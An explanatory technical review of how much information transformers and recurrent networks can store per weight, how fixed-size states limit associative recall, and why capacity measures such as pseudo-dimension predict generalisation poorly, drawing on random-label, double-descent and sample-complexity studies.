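In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies instead of random tokens. Transformers that saw each biography 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, even without their feed-forward layers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 1 bit at 100 exposures. Its own experiments allowed up to 40,000 exposures.

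Basareh and colleagues generated random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the smallest hidden size at which a one-layer transformer could learn all n of them. For n between 45 and 49,920, the answer closely followed

d ≈ 2.76 · ln(n + 81) − 10.1.

The number of facts thus grows exponentially with hidden size. This does not contradict linear storage, because every entity in these datasets has its own token and every token has its own d weights in the vocabulary table, so the table grows along with the facts.

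The largest dataset has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities and contains about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had d = 19 and only 4,617 weights outside the vocabulary table. To hold all the information, those weights would each have to store 152 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can, so most of it must be in the table, which has about 316,000 weights. Counting every weight, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off.

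A second experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the vocabulary. A hidden size of 6 was enough for 9,216 entities and one relation, but 96 entities and 96 relations required 45. The first model has about 55,800 weights and stores 2.2 bits per weight, while the second has about 33,600 and stores 1.8. The required hidden size differs by a factor of 7.5, but storage per weight hardly changes.

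### Recurrent models and transformers under one protocol

Collins and colleagues measured 5 bits per parameter in recurrent networks, and Morris and colleagues measured 3.5 in transformers, but they used different tests, so these figures do not show that recurrent networks store more. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained both kinds of model on the same biographies for the same number of steps. The recurrent models were Mamba-2 and two forms of linear attention, GLA and Gated DeltaNet, all of which summarise the past in a state of fixed size.

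Allen-Zhu gave every model the same extra layers for mixing neighbouring tokens, and the recurrent models then stored about 40 per cent more than the transformers. But each biography appeared only 100 times in training. Allen-Zhu chose this number because the differences between architectures shrink at 1,000 exposures, and describes the experiment as a comparison of learning speed.

| Measurement | Models | Data | Bits per weight |
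|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Six recurrent architectures | One random yes/no label per input | 3 to 6 |
| Morris and colleagues | Transformers, 1 to 8 layers | 64 random tokens per sequence | 3.5 |
| Song and Ye | Transformers, 2 layers | One random label per input | 0.8 |
| *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | Transformers | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Transformers, 1 layer | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |

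*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier transformer results as 2 to 4 bits per weight, and Song and Ye's figure is below that range. The type of data and the length of training affect the number of bits stored per weight at least as much as the architecture does.

### Why depth and sequence length add so little

Trained models store much less than the theoretical bounds allow. At 3.5 bits per weight, the ReLU recurrent layer with hidden size 128 would store about 116,000 bits. The region-counting bound allows it to shatter up to 3.3 million sequences of only five steps, and at 1,000 steps the digit-reading construction shatters 91 sequences per weight. Collins and colleagues found that storage rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, whereas Koiran and Sontag's bound keeps growing with the number of steps, T.

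Numerical precision explains part of the difference, because 16-bit weights cannot store more than 16W bits. But trained models store much less than that. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. In the 2024 biography experiments, rounding trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce storage, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. So the information is in the leading digits. Digit reading also needs the later digits, where training apparently does not store labels.

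Basareh and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, even when the data is random, a transformer can memorise the labels of n sequences with on the order of √n weights, up to logarithmic factors. For 49,920 yes/no labels, √n is about 223, so each weight would have to hold more than 200 bits. This is possible in exact arithmetic, but the number formats used in training have far fewer bits per weight.

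Optimisation accounts for much of the remaining gap. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required hidden size grew like n^0.73 to n^0.77 instead of log n. Adding layers leads to the same difficulty. At a fixed hidden size of 8, the number of facts the model could learn grew more slowly than the number of layers, roughly like L^0.65 or log L. Successful one-layer runs typically needed half of the training budget and deeper ones needed 77 to 91 per cent, so a larger budget might have helped the deeper models more.

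The tests themselves may partly explain the missing dependence on T. Collins and colleagues used inputs that did not change over time, and Morris and colleagues used only 64-token sequences. Neither experiment used sequences like those in the digit-reading proof, where the position of one symbol determines which digit to return.

### How much a fixed-size state can recall

Models also store information in their hidden state while they read. The standard test is associative recall, in which the model reads K key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and has to return its value.

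Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how Mamba stores and recalls key-value pairs in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. A short convolution joins each value to the key before it. The model compresses both into short vectors, multiplies them to form a d × s matrix, and adds this matrix to its state, where d is the hidden size and s is a separate setting called the state size. Multiplying the state by the compressed query returns the matching value plus noise from the other pairs. The noise arises because the compressed keys are only nearly perpendicular to one another.

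The answer is correct if the signal exceeds the largest noise among the N tokens of the vocabulary, which is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This gives

probability of recall ≈ Φ( √(s·d / (aK + s)) − √(2 ln N) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for many.

With N = 1,024, K = 64, s = 16, d = 64 and one query, the predicted probability is 44 per cent. Doubling the hidden size raises it to 91 per cent, and doubling the state size instead raises it to 81 per cent. For large K, a model can recall about s·d/(2 ln N) pairs, or roughly 0.7 bits for each of the s·d numbers. As with weights, this is far less than the precision of the numbers allows.

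Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified, linear Mamba. Trained versions followed it closely, and the full Mamba followed the same curve with the value of *a* about half as large. They tested vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and kept the best result from several random starts, because they wanted to know whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. For a model with L layers, L·s replaces s in the formula. Pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion weights showed the same qualitative pattern, with accuracy falling as the number of pairs grew.

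State size does not always determine how much a model can recall. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) measures how many items different architectures can recall with at least 99 per cent accuracy from sequences of length 32. In the largest test, the transformer recalled all 10 items, GLA recalled 9 and a simpler linear transformer recalled 3. Mamba recalled only one, and raising its state size from 16 to 64 made no difference. In the delayed-input task of Arda and colleagues, by contrast, Mamba-2 improved mainly with the size of its recurrent state, while the transformer improved with the length of its context.

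Training explains at least some of the failures. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave small recurrent models the same state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 weights each. On 32 key-value pairs, whose values total only about 150 bits, a gated linear-attention model scored 52 per cent without a short convolution and 98 per cent with one, although the convolution adds nothing to the state. Raising the learning rate alone took the model without the convolution to 87 per cent.

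A harder version of the test put a long run of distracting tokens after four pairs. The models scored no better than chance, even though the four values contain only about 23 bits. Boesch and Wee then trained the same architecture with the query close to the pairs at first and moved it further away over time, and accuracy rose from 2 to 100 per cent. This training worked for seven out of ten random starts, compared with one in ten without it. The models are tiny and the results preliminary, but the failure cannot be a limit on the architecture's capacity, because it disappeared without any change to the architecture.

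## Does a capacity ranking predict how well models learn?

A capacity ranking is a poor guide to how well models learn. Once networks are large enough to fit their training data, larger ones usually do at least as well on new data as smaller ones. The number of examples a model needs depends more on the task and the training method than on pseudo-dimension. Capacity decides the outcome mainly when a model is too small for its data or when the labels follow no pattern.

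The sample-complexity theorem suggests the opposite, that a model with a larger capacity needs more data or does worse with the same data. In the theorem, the number of examples that guarantees success grows in proportion to the pseudo-dimension.

### Guarantees that need too many examples

The smallest recurrent network that Akpinar and colleagues trained had a hidden size of 256 and read up to 324 numbers. Region counting limits its pseudo-dimension to about 660 million, and the textbook formula then requires about 98 trillion training sequences to come within 0.1 of the best function in the class. The guarantee for 16-bit weights requires far fewer, about 147 million. Their networks gave reasonable results after training on as few as 4,000 sequences.

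With only 4,000 sequences, the 16-bit guarantee is that the error will be within 19 of the best in the class, but no error can exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) described almost all existing bounds as vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time. Bounds based on the size of the weights can also be vacuous, and those that Cheng and colleagues calculated for recurrent networks were all above 1.

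A model can learn well even when its bound is vacuous, because the theorem only limits how badly learning can go. A 2016 experiment showed that, for many networks, bounds based on the architecture alone would stay vacuous even with better proofs.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. They did not change the architecture, the training method or its settings. The table shows the runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

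| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

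With random labels, Inception's training accuracy is 90 points higher than its test accuracy. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples is the same for random and true labels. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it is too loose to be useful for the true ones.

The four networks also have similar numbers of weights, and all fit the true training labels perfectly. But their test accuracy ranges from 51 to 86 per cent, and the network with the most weights is among the worst.

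The same thing happened on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes, without any retuning. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. Weight decay did not stop Inception or the fully connected networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet failed to fit them when Zhang and colleagues used it.

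A network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs can fit any outputs on m different inputs of D numbers each, using only 2m + D weights. All the ReLUs share one input weight vector a, chosen so that a·x is different for every input. The inputs are sorted by a·x, and each ReLU has a threshold just below the value for one of them. The first input then switches on only the first ReLU, the second switches on the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one after another to give each input its required output. The total consists of D weights for a, m thresholds and m output weights. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

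*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels rule out one possible defence of capacity, that training uses only a small, simple part of the hypothesis class. If the part that training can reach were simple, the network would have had a high training error on the random labels, but its error was almost zero.

A better defence measures the trained model instead of the class. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing models before seeing the data, and the trained model has a description of k bits. Giving each description a share 2⁻ᵏ of the allowed failure probability δ turns Hoeffding's inequality into a bound on the gap between training error and true error:

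gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 26 percentage points, however large its architecture is. A model that reproduces a typical list of 50,000 random labels in ten classes needs at least about 166,000 bits, which raises the bound to at least 107 points. The formula therefore gives different bounds for the two experiments, which no measure of the architecture alone can do. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea by comparing a distribution over weights chosen before training with one that describes the trained model, and they grow with the difference between the two. Dziugaite and Roy used one in 2017 to get a non-vacuous guarantee.

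### Larger networks and the generalisation gap

A vacuous bound could still rank models in the right order. Jiang and colleagues tested this for 40 complexity measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. All the models were convolutional networks, and training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 models.

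They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A pair is ordered correctly when the model with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap between test and training error.

| Measure | All models | Only depth varies | Only width varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
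| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| Norm-based bound (spectral norms) | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.269 |

The VC bound extended the one by Bartlett and colleagues. It ordered about 95 per cent of pairs of networks wrongly when only the depth changed, because the deeper network nearly always had the smaller generalization gap, and about 59 per cent wrongly when only the width changed. The sharpness measures did best. They measure how far the weights can move before the training error rises above a limit, so they depend on the solution reached in training.

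Jiang and colleagues discarded the few models that could not reach the target loss, so every remaining network had enough capacity for its data. Their result therefore doesn't show how networks that are too small compare with larger ones.

Later work also found that how well the other measures perform depends on the test conditions. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the exercise with three convolutional architectures and tested them on corrupted versions of the images. No family of measures was reliable under all conditions. They also used each measure to choose one model from each of 26 groups, and scored the choice from 0 (the model with the smallest gap) to 1 (the model with the largest). The best sharpness measure scored 0.132, compared with 0.178 for picking the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images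 and 0.394 for a random choice. Neither study included recurrent networks or transformers.

### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model grows and then rises as it starts to overfit. In many experiments the error peaks at about the size where the model first fits its training data perfectly, then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this second fall double descent in 2019.

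It appears even in linear models, where the pseudo-dimension is known exactly. A weighted sum of D inputs without a constant has pseudo-dimension D. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the labels are pure noise with variance 1, so that the best prediction is always 0. Train on m examples by least squares, and if several settings of the weights fit perfectly, take the smallest. The expected extra error is D/(m − D − 1) when D is below m − 1, and m/(D − m − 1) when D is above m + 1. For m = 100:

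| Pseudo-dimension D | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 0.25 | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

Near D = 100 there is only about one way to fit the data, and it usually requires very large weights. With more inputs there are many ways, and the solution with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the weights. A model with pseudo-dimension 1,000 therefore does better than one with 20. But if the labels contain a real signal, that solution keeps on average only a fraction m/D of it, so adding inputs eventually stops helping.

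Neural networks behave similarly. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the best-known experiments, by Nakkiran and colleagues (2019). They made 15 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, then trained networks of increasing width on it for up to 4,000 passes through the data. The second descent appeared as they increased the width, the training time or a transformer's hidden size (its embedding dimension).

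*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) varied the hidden size of translation transformers, keeping the feed-forward layers four times as wide. The models trained for 80,000 steps, without dropout or weight decay, on a German–English dataset and on 200,000 sentences of a French–English one. Test error showed double descent on both datasets.

More recent experiments confirm that enlarging a network beyond the size needed for a perfect fit usually improves its test accuracy. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a network for recognising handwritten digits first fitted its training set perfectly with 27,562 weights, about 2.8 per training image. Its test accuracy was 95.4 per cent at that size and 96.9 per cent with 93 weights per image. On CIFAR-10, the test error of a convolutional network peaked near the point of perfect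 fit, then fell steadily as the network grew to 4.15 million weights.

The peak matters less in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is no longer expected when training stops early, and it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. This explains why larger language models usually just get better. The capacity ranking still fails to predict this improvement, because it implies that larger models should get worse.

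The strongest reply is that the number of weights, and any capacity that grows with it, was the wrong measure from the start. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) instead uses the effective dimension, which counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Each direction adds λ/(λ + α), where λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and α is a fixed constant, so a sharply curved direction counts as almost 1 and a flat one as almost 0. Among models that fit their training data, the effective dimension was highest for those barely large enough to do so and fell as models grew. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that, past the peak in test error, larger models fit the training data equally well but can be more compressible, and that PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the second descent.

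A capacity measured in bits does predict where test loss peaks. Morris and colleagues trained language models on datasets of increasing size and compared the information in each dataset with the capacity they had measured on random tokens. Test performance got worse as the information in the dataset approached the capacity and improved rapidly once it exceeded the capacity. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a related peak in transformers trained on data in which a tenth of the tokens came from repeated text. Repeating the text a few times or very many times did little harm. The damage was greatest in between, at about the point where the models had nearly memorised the repeated text.

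### The task sets the number of examples

Two architectures can need very different amounts of data for the same task, for reasons unrelated to pseudo-dimension. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini et al., 2025) proves this for a retrieval task. The input is a sequence of T tokens. Each token contains a list of p random numbers and the positions of q other tokens, and the correct output at that token is a fixed function of the numbers at those q positions. For example, with q = 1 and a linear function, token 3 might point to position 8, and the correct output at token 3 would be a weighted sum of the numbers in token 8. The model has to learn both the weights and how to follow the pointers.

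A one-layer transformer with q attention heads can learn the task from a number of sequences that depends on T only through logarithms. Each head finds one of the positions, as in index lookup, and the feed-forward part computes the function. With q = 1, p = 10 and a feed-forward width of 100, the main term in the number of examples is about 1,200/ε² for an error of ε, leaving out constants and assuming the outputs are clipped to a fixed range. Too few heads can prevent learning, however many examples there are. For one version of the task, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the squared error with H heads is at least 1 − (q + p)H/(qp). With q = 10 and p = 100, the squared error with one head is at least 0.89.

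As with index lookup, the hidden size of a recurrent network must grow almost in proportion to T, unless its weights become extremely large. The new result is that the number of training sequences must also grow at least as fast as some fixed power of T, even if the network is large enough.

The proof considers a learner that picks the weights with the smallest total size among those with a small enough training error. Solving the task properly requires weights whose size grows like √T, while memorising m training sequences requires a size that grows as a power of m and does not depend on T. When m is small compared with T, memorising takes smaller weights, so the learner memorises. The result depends on this preference for small weights, and a different learner might do better.

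In a simpler version of the task, every token points to the same q positions. Recurrent networks can learn this from a number of sequences that grows only with powers of log T, because they need to remember only q tokens, but feedforward networks still cannot. Their first layer multiplies the whole input, T·p numbers, by a weight matrix, and training with weight decay makes each row of this matrix a linear combination of the m training inputs. The network therefore ignores any part of a new input outside the span of the training inputs, which has at most m dimensions. For q = 1 and labels with variance 1, its worst-case squared error is at least 1 − m/(Tp), whatever its width. With T = 100 and p = 10, it needs at least 500 examples to reach an error of one half.

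Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained all three kinds of network with p = 10 and q = 1, and counted the sequences each needed to reach a fixed test error, averaged over five runs. On the full task, feedforward and recurrent networks needed a large number of sequences as T increased, while transformers needed far fewer. On the simpler task, recurrent networks needed about as many as transformers. The target error for the full task was 0.7, and always answering 0 gives an error of 1, so the experiment shows how quickly the models started to learn, not how well they performed after full training.

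These results agree with the capacity ranking, which puts ReLU recurrent networks above hard-attention transformers on long sequences. But capacity is not the reason, because the lower bound for feedforward networks holds at any width, and the one for recurrent networks holds for any hidden size up to a limit exponential in a power of T. On tasks with a fixed delay, Arda and colleagues found the reverse order, with state-space models needing less memory than transformers.

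### What training finds

The sample-complexity theorem assumes a search of the whole class, but gradient descent starts from small random weights and may stay close to them. Allen-Zhu and Li use this in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* to prove a guarantee for ReLU recurrent networks in which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the hidden size d. Increasing d from a thousand to a million multiplies d²T, the order of the pseudo-dimension, by a million but only doubles log d.

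Their proof has four steps.

1. When the network is very wide, small changes to its recurrent matrix change its output almost linearly.
2. Some small change makes this linear approximation equal to the target function, up to a small error.
3. Gradient descent makes progress almost as good as moving towards that change.
4. The functions within reach of such small changes have a low Rademacher complexity, so a good fit carries over to new data.

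The first version covers only targets that are sums of smooth functions of single tokens, such as the number of times a symbol occurs. Panigrahi and Goyal, in *Learning and Generalization in RNNs*, point out that a network can learn these while ignoring its hidden state. They extend the result to smooth one-hidden-layer functions of the entire sequence, which include parity (whether the number of ones is odd). The number of examples needed then depends on the target's complexity and the sequence length. The two theorems explain why a larger hidden size need not require more data, but they do not predict how much data a real network needs, because neither gives the exponents of its polynomials.

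Experiments that train several architectures on the same task also show that size is rarely decisive. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave models a list of pairs (x, y) with y = βx + noise, where β and the noise differed between sequences. The models then received the index of one pair and a new x, and had to predict the new y with the noise from that pair. For example, if β = 2 and the chosen pair is (1, 2.5), the noise is 0.5, and the answer for x = 3 is 6.5.

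A transformer with 12 layers and three recurrent networks with 3 layers each (an LSTM, a GRU and a plain network) all learned the task at a hidden size of 256. The transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest pairs. But the formulas for standard layers give the transformer about 9.5 million weights, the LSTM 1.6 million and the plain network 0.4 million, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from that of size.

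Tests within the transformer are more informative. Miller and colleagues trained versions without feed-forward layers at 2, 4 and 8 layers, and all learned the task, with somewhat higher errors. A version without attention learned nothing, and its error stayed equal to the variance of the answers. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they cannot combine the pairs. They can still have a large pseudo-dimension, since the lower bound for the transformer block used only the feed-forward part.

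They also divided eight attention heads among different numbers of layers. The error fell as the number of layers grew and was lowest with eight layers of one head each.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a related task, in which a model is given pairs (x, y) from an unknown linear rule and must predict y for a new x. The researchers read a prediction from each layer and compared it with standard algorithms. The transformer's predictions improved from layer to layer in the same way as Newton's method for inverting a matrix, with each middle layer improving them about as much as three iterations. Each iteration squares the remaining error, so an error of 10 per cent becomes 1 per cent and then 0.01 per cent. Adding layers raises the capacity of both transformers and LSTMs, but in this experiment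 the LSTM's predictions did not improve across layers.

Sometimes architecture makes almost no difference, as with the equally large recurrent networks that Collins and colleagues trained on text.

### Dependent tokens and longer sequences

The predictions that a model makes within one text are not independent examples. How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For one fixed model, if the losses at any two positions in a text have correlation ρ, the average over T positions is as reliable as the average over

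T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With T = 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the thousand predictions to about 91, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about 10. Ranking models by capacity says nothing about this factor, because it depends on the data.

Proofs usually avoid the problem by counting each sequence as one example. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove their transformer guarantee for a learner that sees the label at only one random position in each sequence. The same guarantee holds when the learner sees all T labels, so the proof shows no benefit from the other T − 1 labels.

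The theorem also assumes that training and test sequences come from the same distribution. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) proves a guarantee for transformers trained on sequences of varying length, with no factor for the maximum length. The input must be a smooth signal, and longer sequences must sample the same time interval more finely. This assumption fits physical measurements but not text. The guarantee still applies only if test sequences have the same mix of lengths as the training data.

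It also improves very slowly. For tokens of p numbers and a target with smoothness β, the error shrinks like (log log m / log m)^(β/(p+2)) as the number of sequences m grows. With p = β = 1, increasing m from a million to a trillion reduces this expression by only about 14 per cent.

A model that fits its training sequences well can fail badly on longer ones. For example, the one-weight recurrent network h(t) = a·h(t−1) + x(t) counts the ones in a sequence when a = 1. If training ends at a = 1.001, the network returns about 105 on a sequence of 100 ones, an error of 5 per cent, but about 21.9 million on a sequence of 10,000 ones. This happens even though the pseudo-dimension of the class grows only like log T, where T is the sequence length. A more accurate fit at length 100 would have avoided the failure, but the guarantee for length 100 does not require that accuracy. Larger models face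 the same difficulty. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that transformers generalize to longer inputs in some structured logical tasks but fail to do so in other simple ones.

### Where capacity does decide the outcome

Capacity gives a lower bound on the data needed when the task can be any function in the class. For yes/no outputs, a learner with fewer than about 1/(32ε) examples per unit of VC dimension can fail to reach an error of ε on some target and distribution. The ReLU recurrent layer with hidden size 313 shatters at least 18.3 million sequences of 1,000 steps, so it can need about 5.7 million training sequences to reach an error of 0.1. Unlike most prediction tasks, the hard targets are arbitrary tables of labels, such as lists of unrelated facts, where knowing some entries gives no information about the others.

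Capacity also limits what a small model can fit. Basareh and colleagues fitted a logarithmic formula to the hidden size needed for random facts. It explained 99.7 per cent of the variation across 11 dataset sizes, and a statistical test rejected a power law. Most of the weights are in the vocabulary table, which has about 16,640 for each unit of hidden size. With 16-bit weights, a model with a hidden size of 2 can store only about 530,000 bits. The largest dataset contains about 700,000, so no training method could make such a model learn every fact. In practice, the hidden size would have to be about 12 at the 3.5 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, and the smallest model that succeeded had a hidden size of 19.
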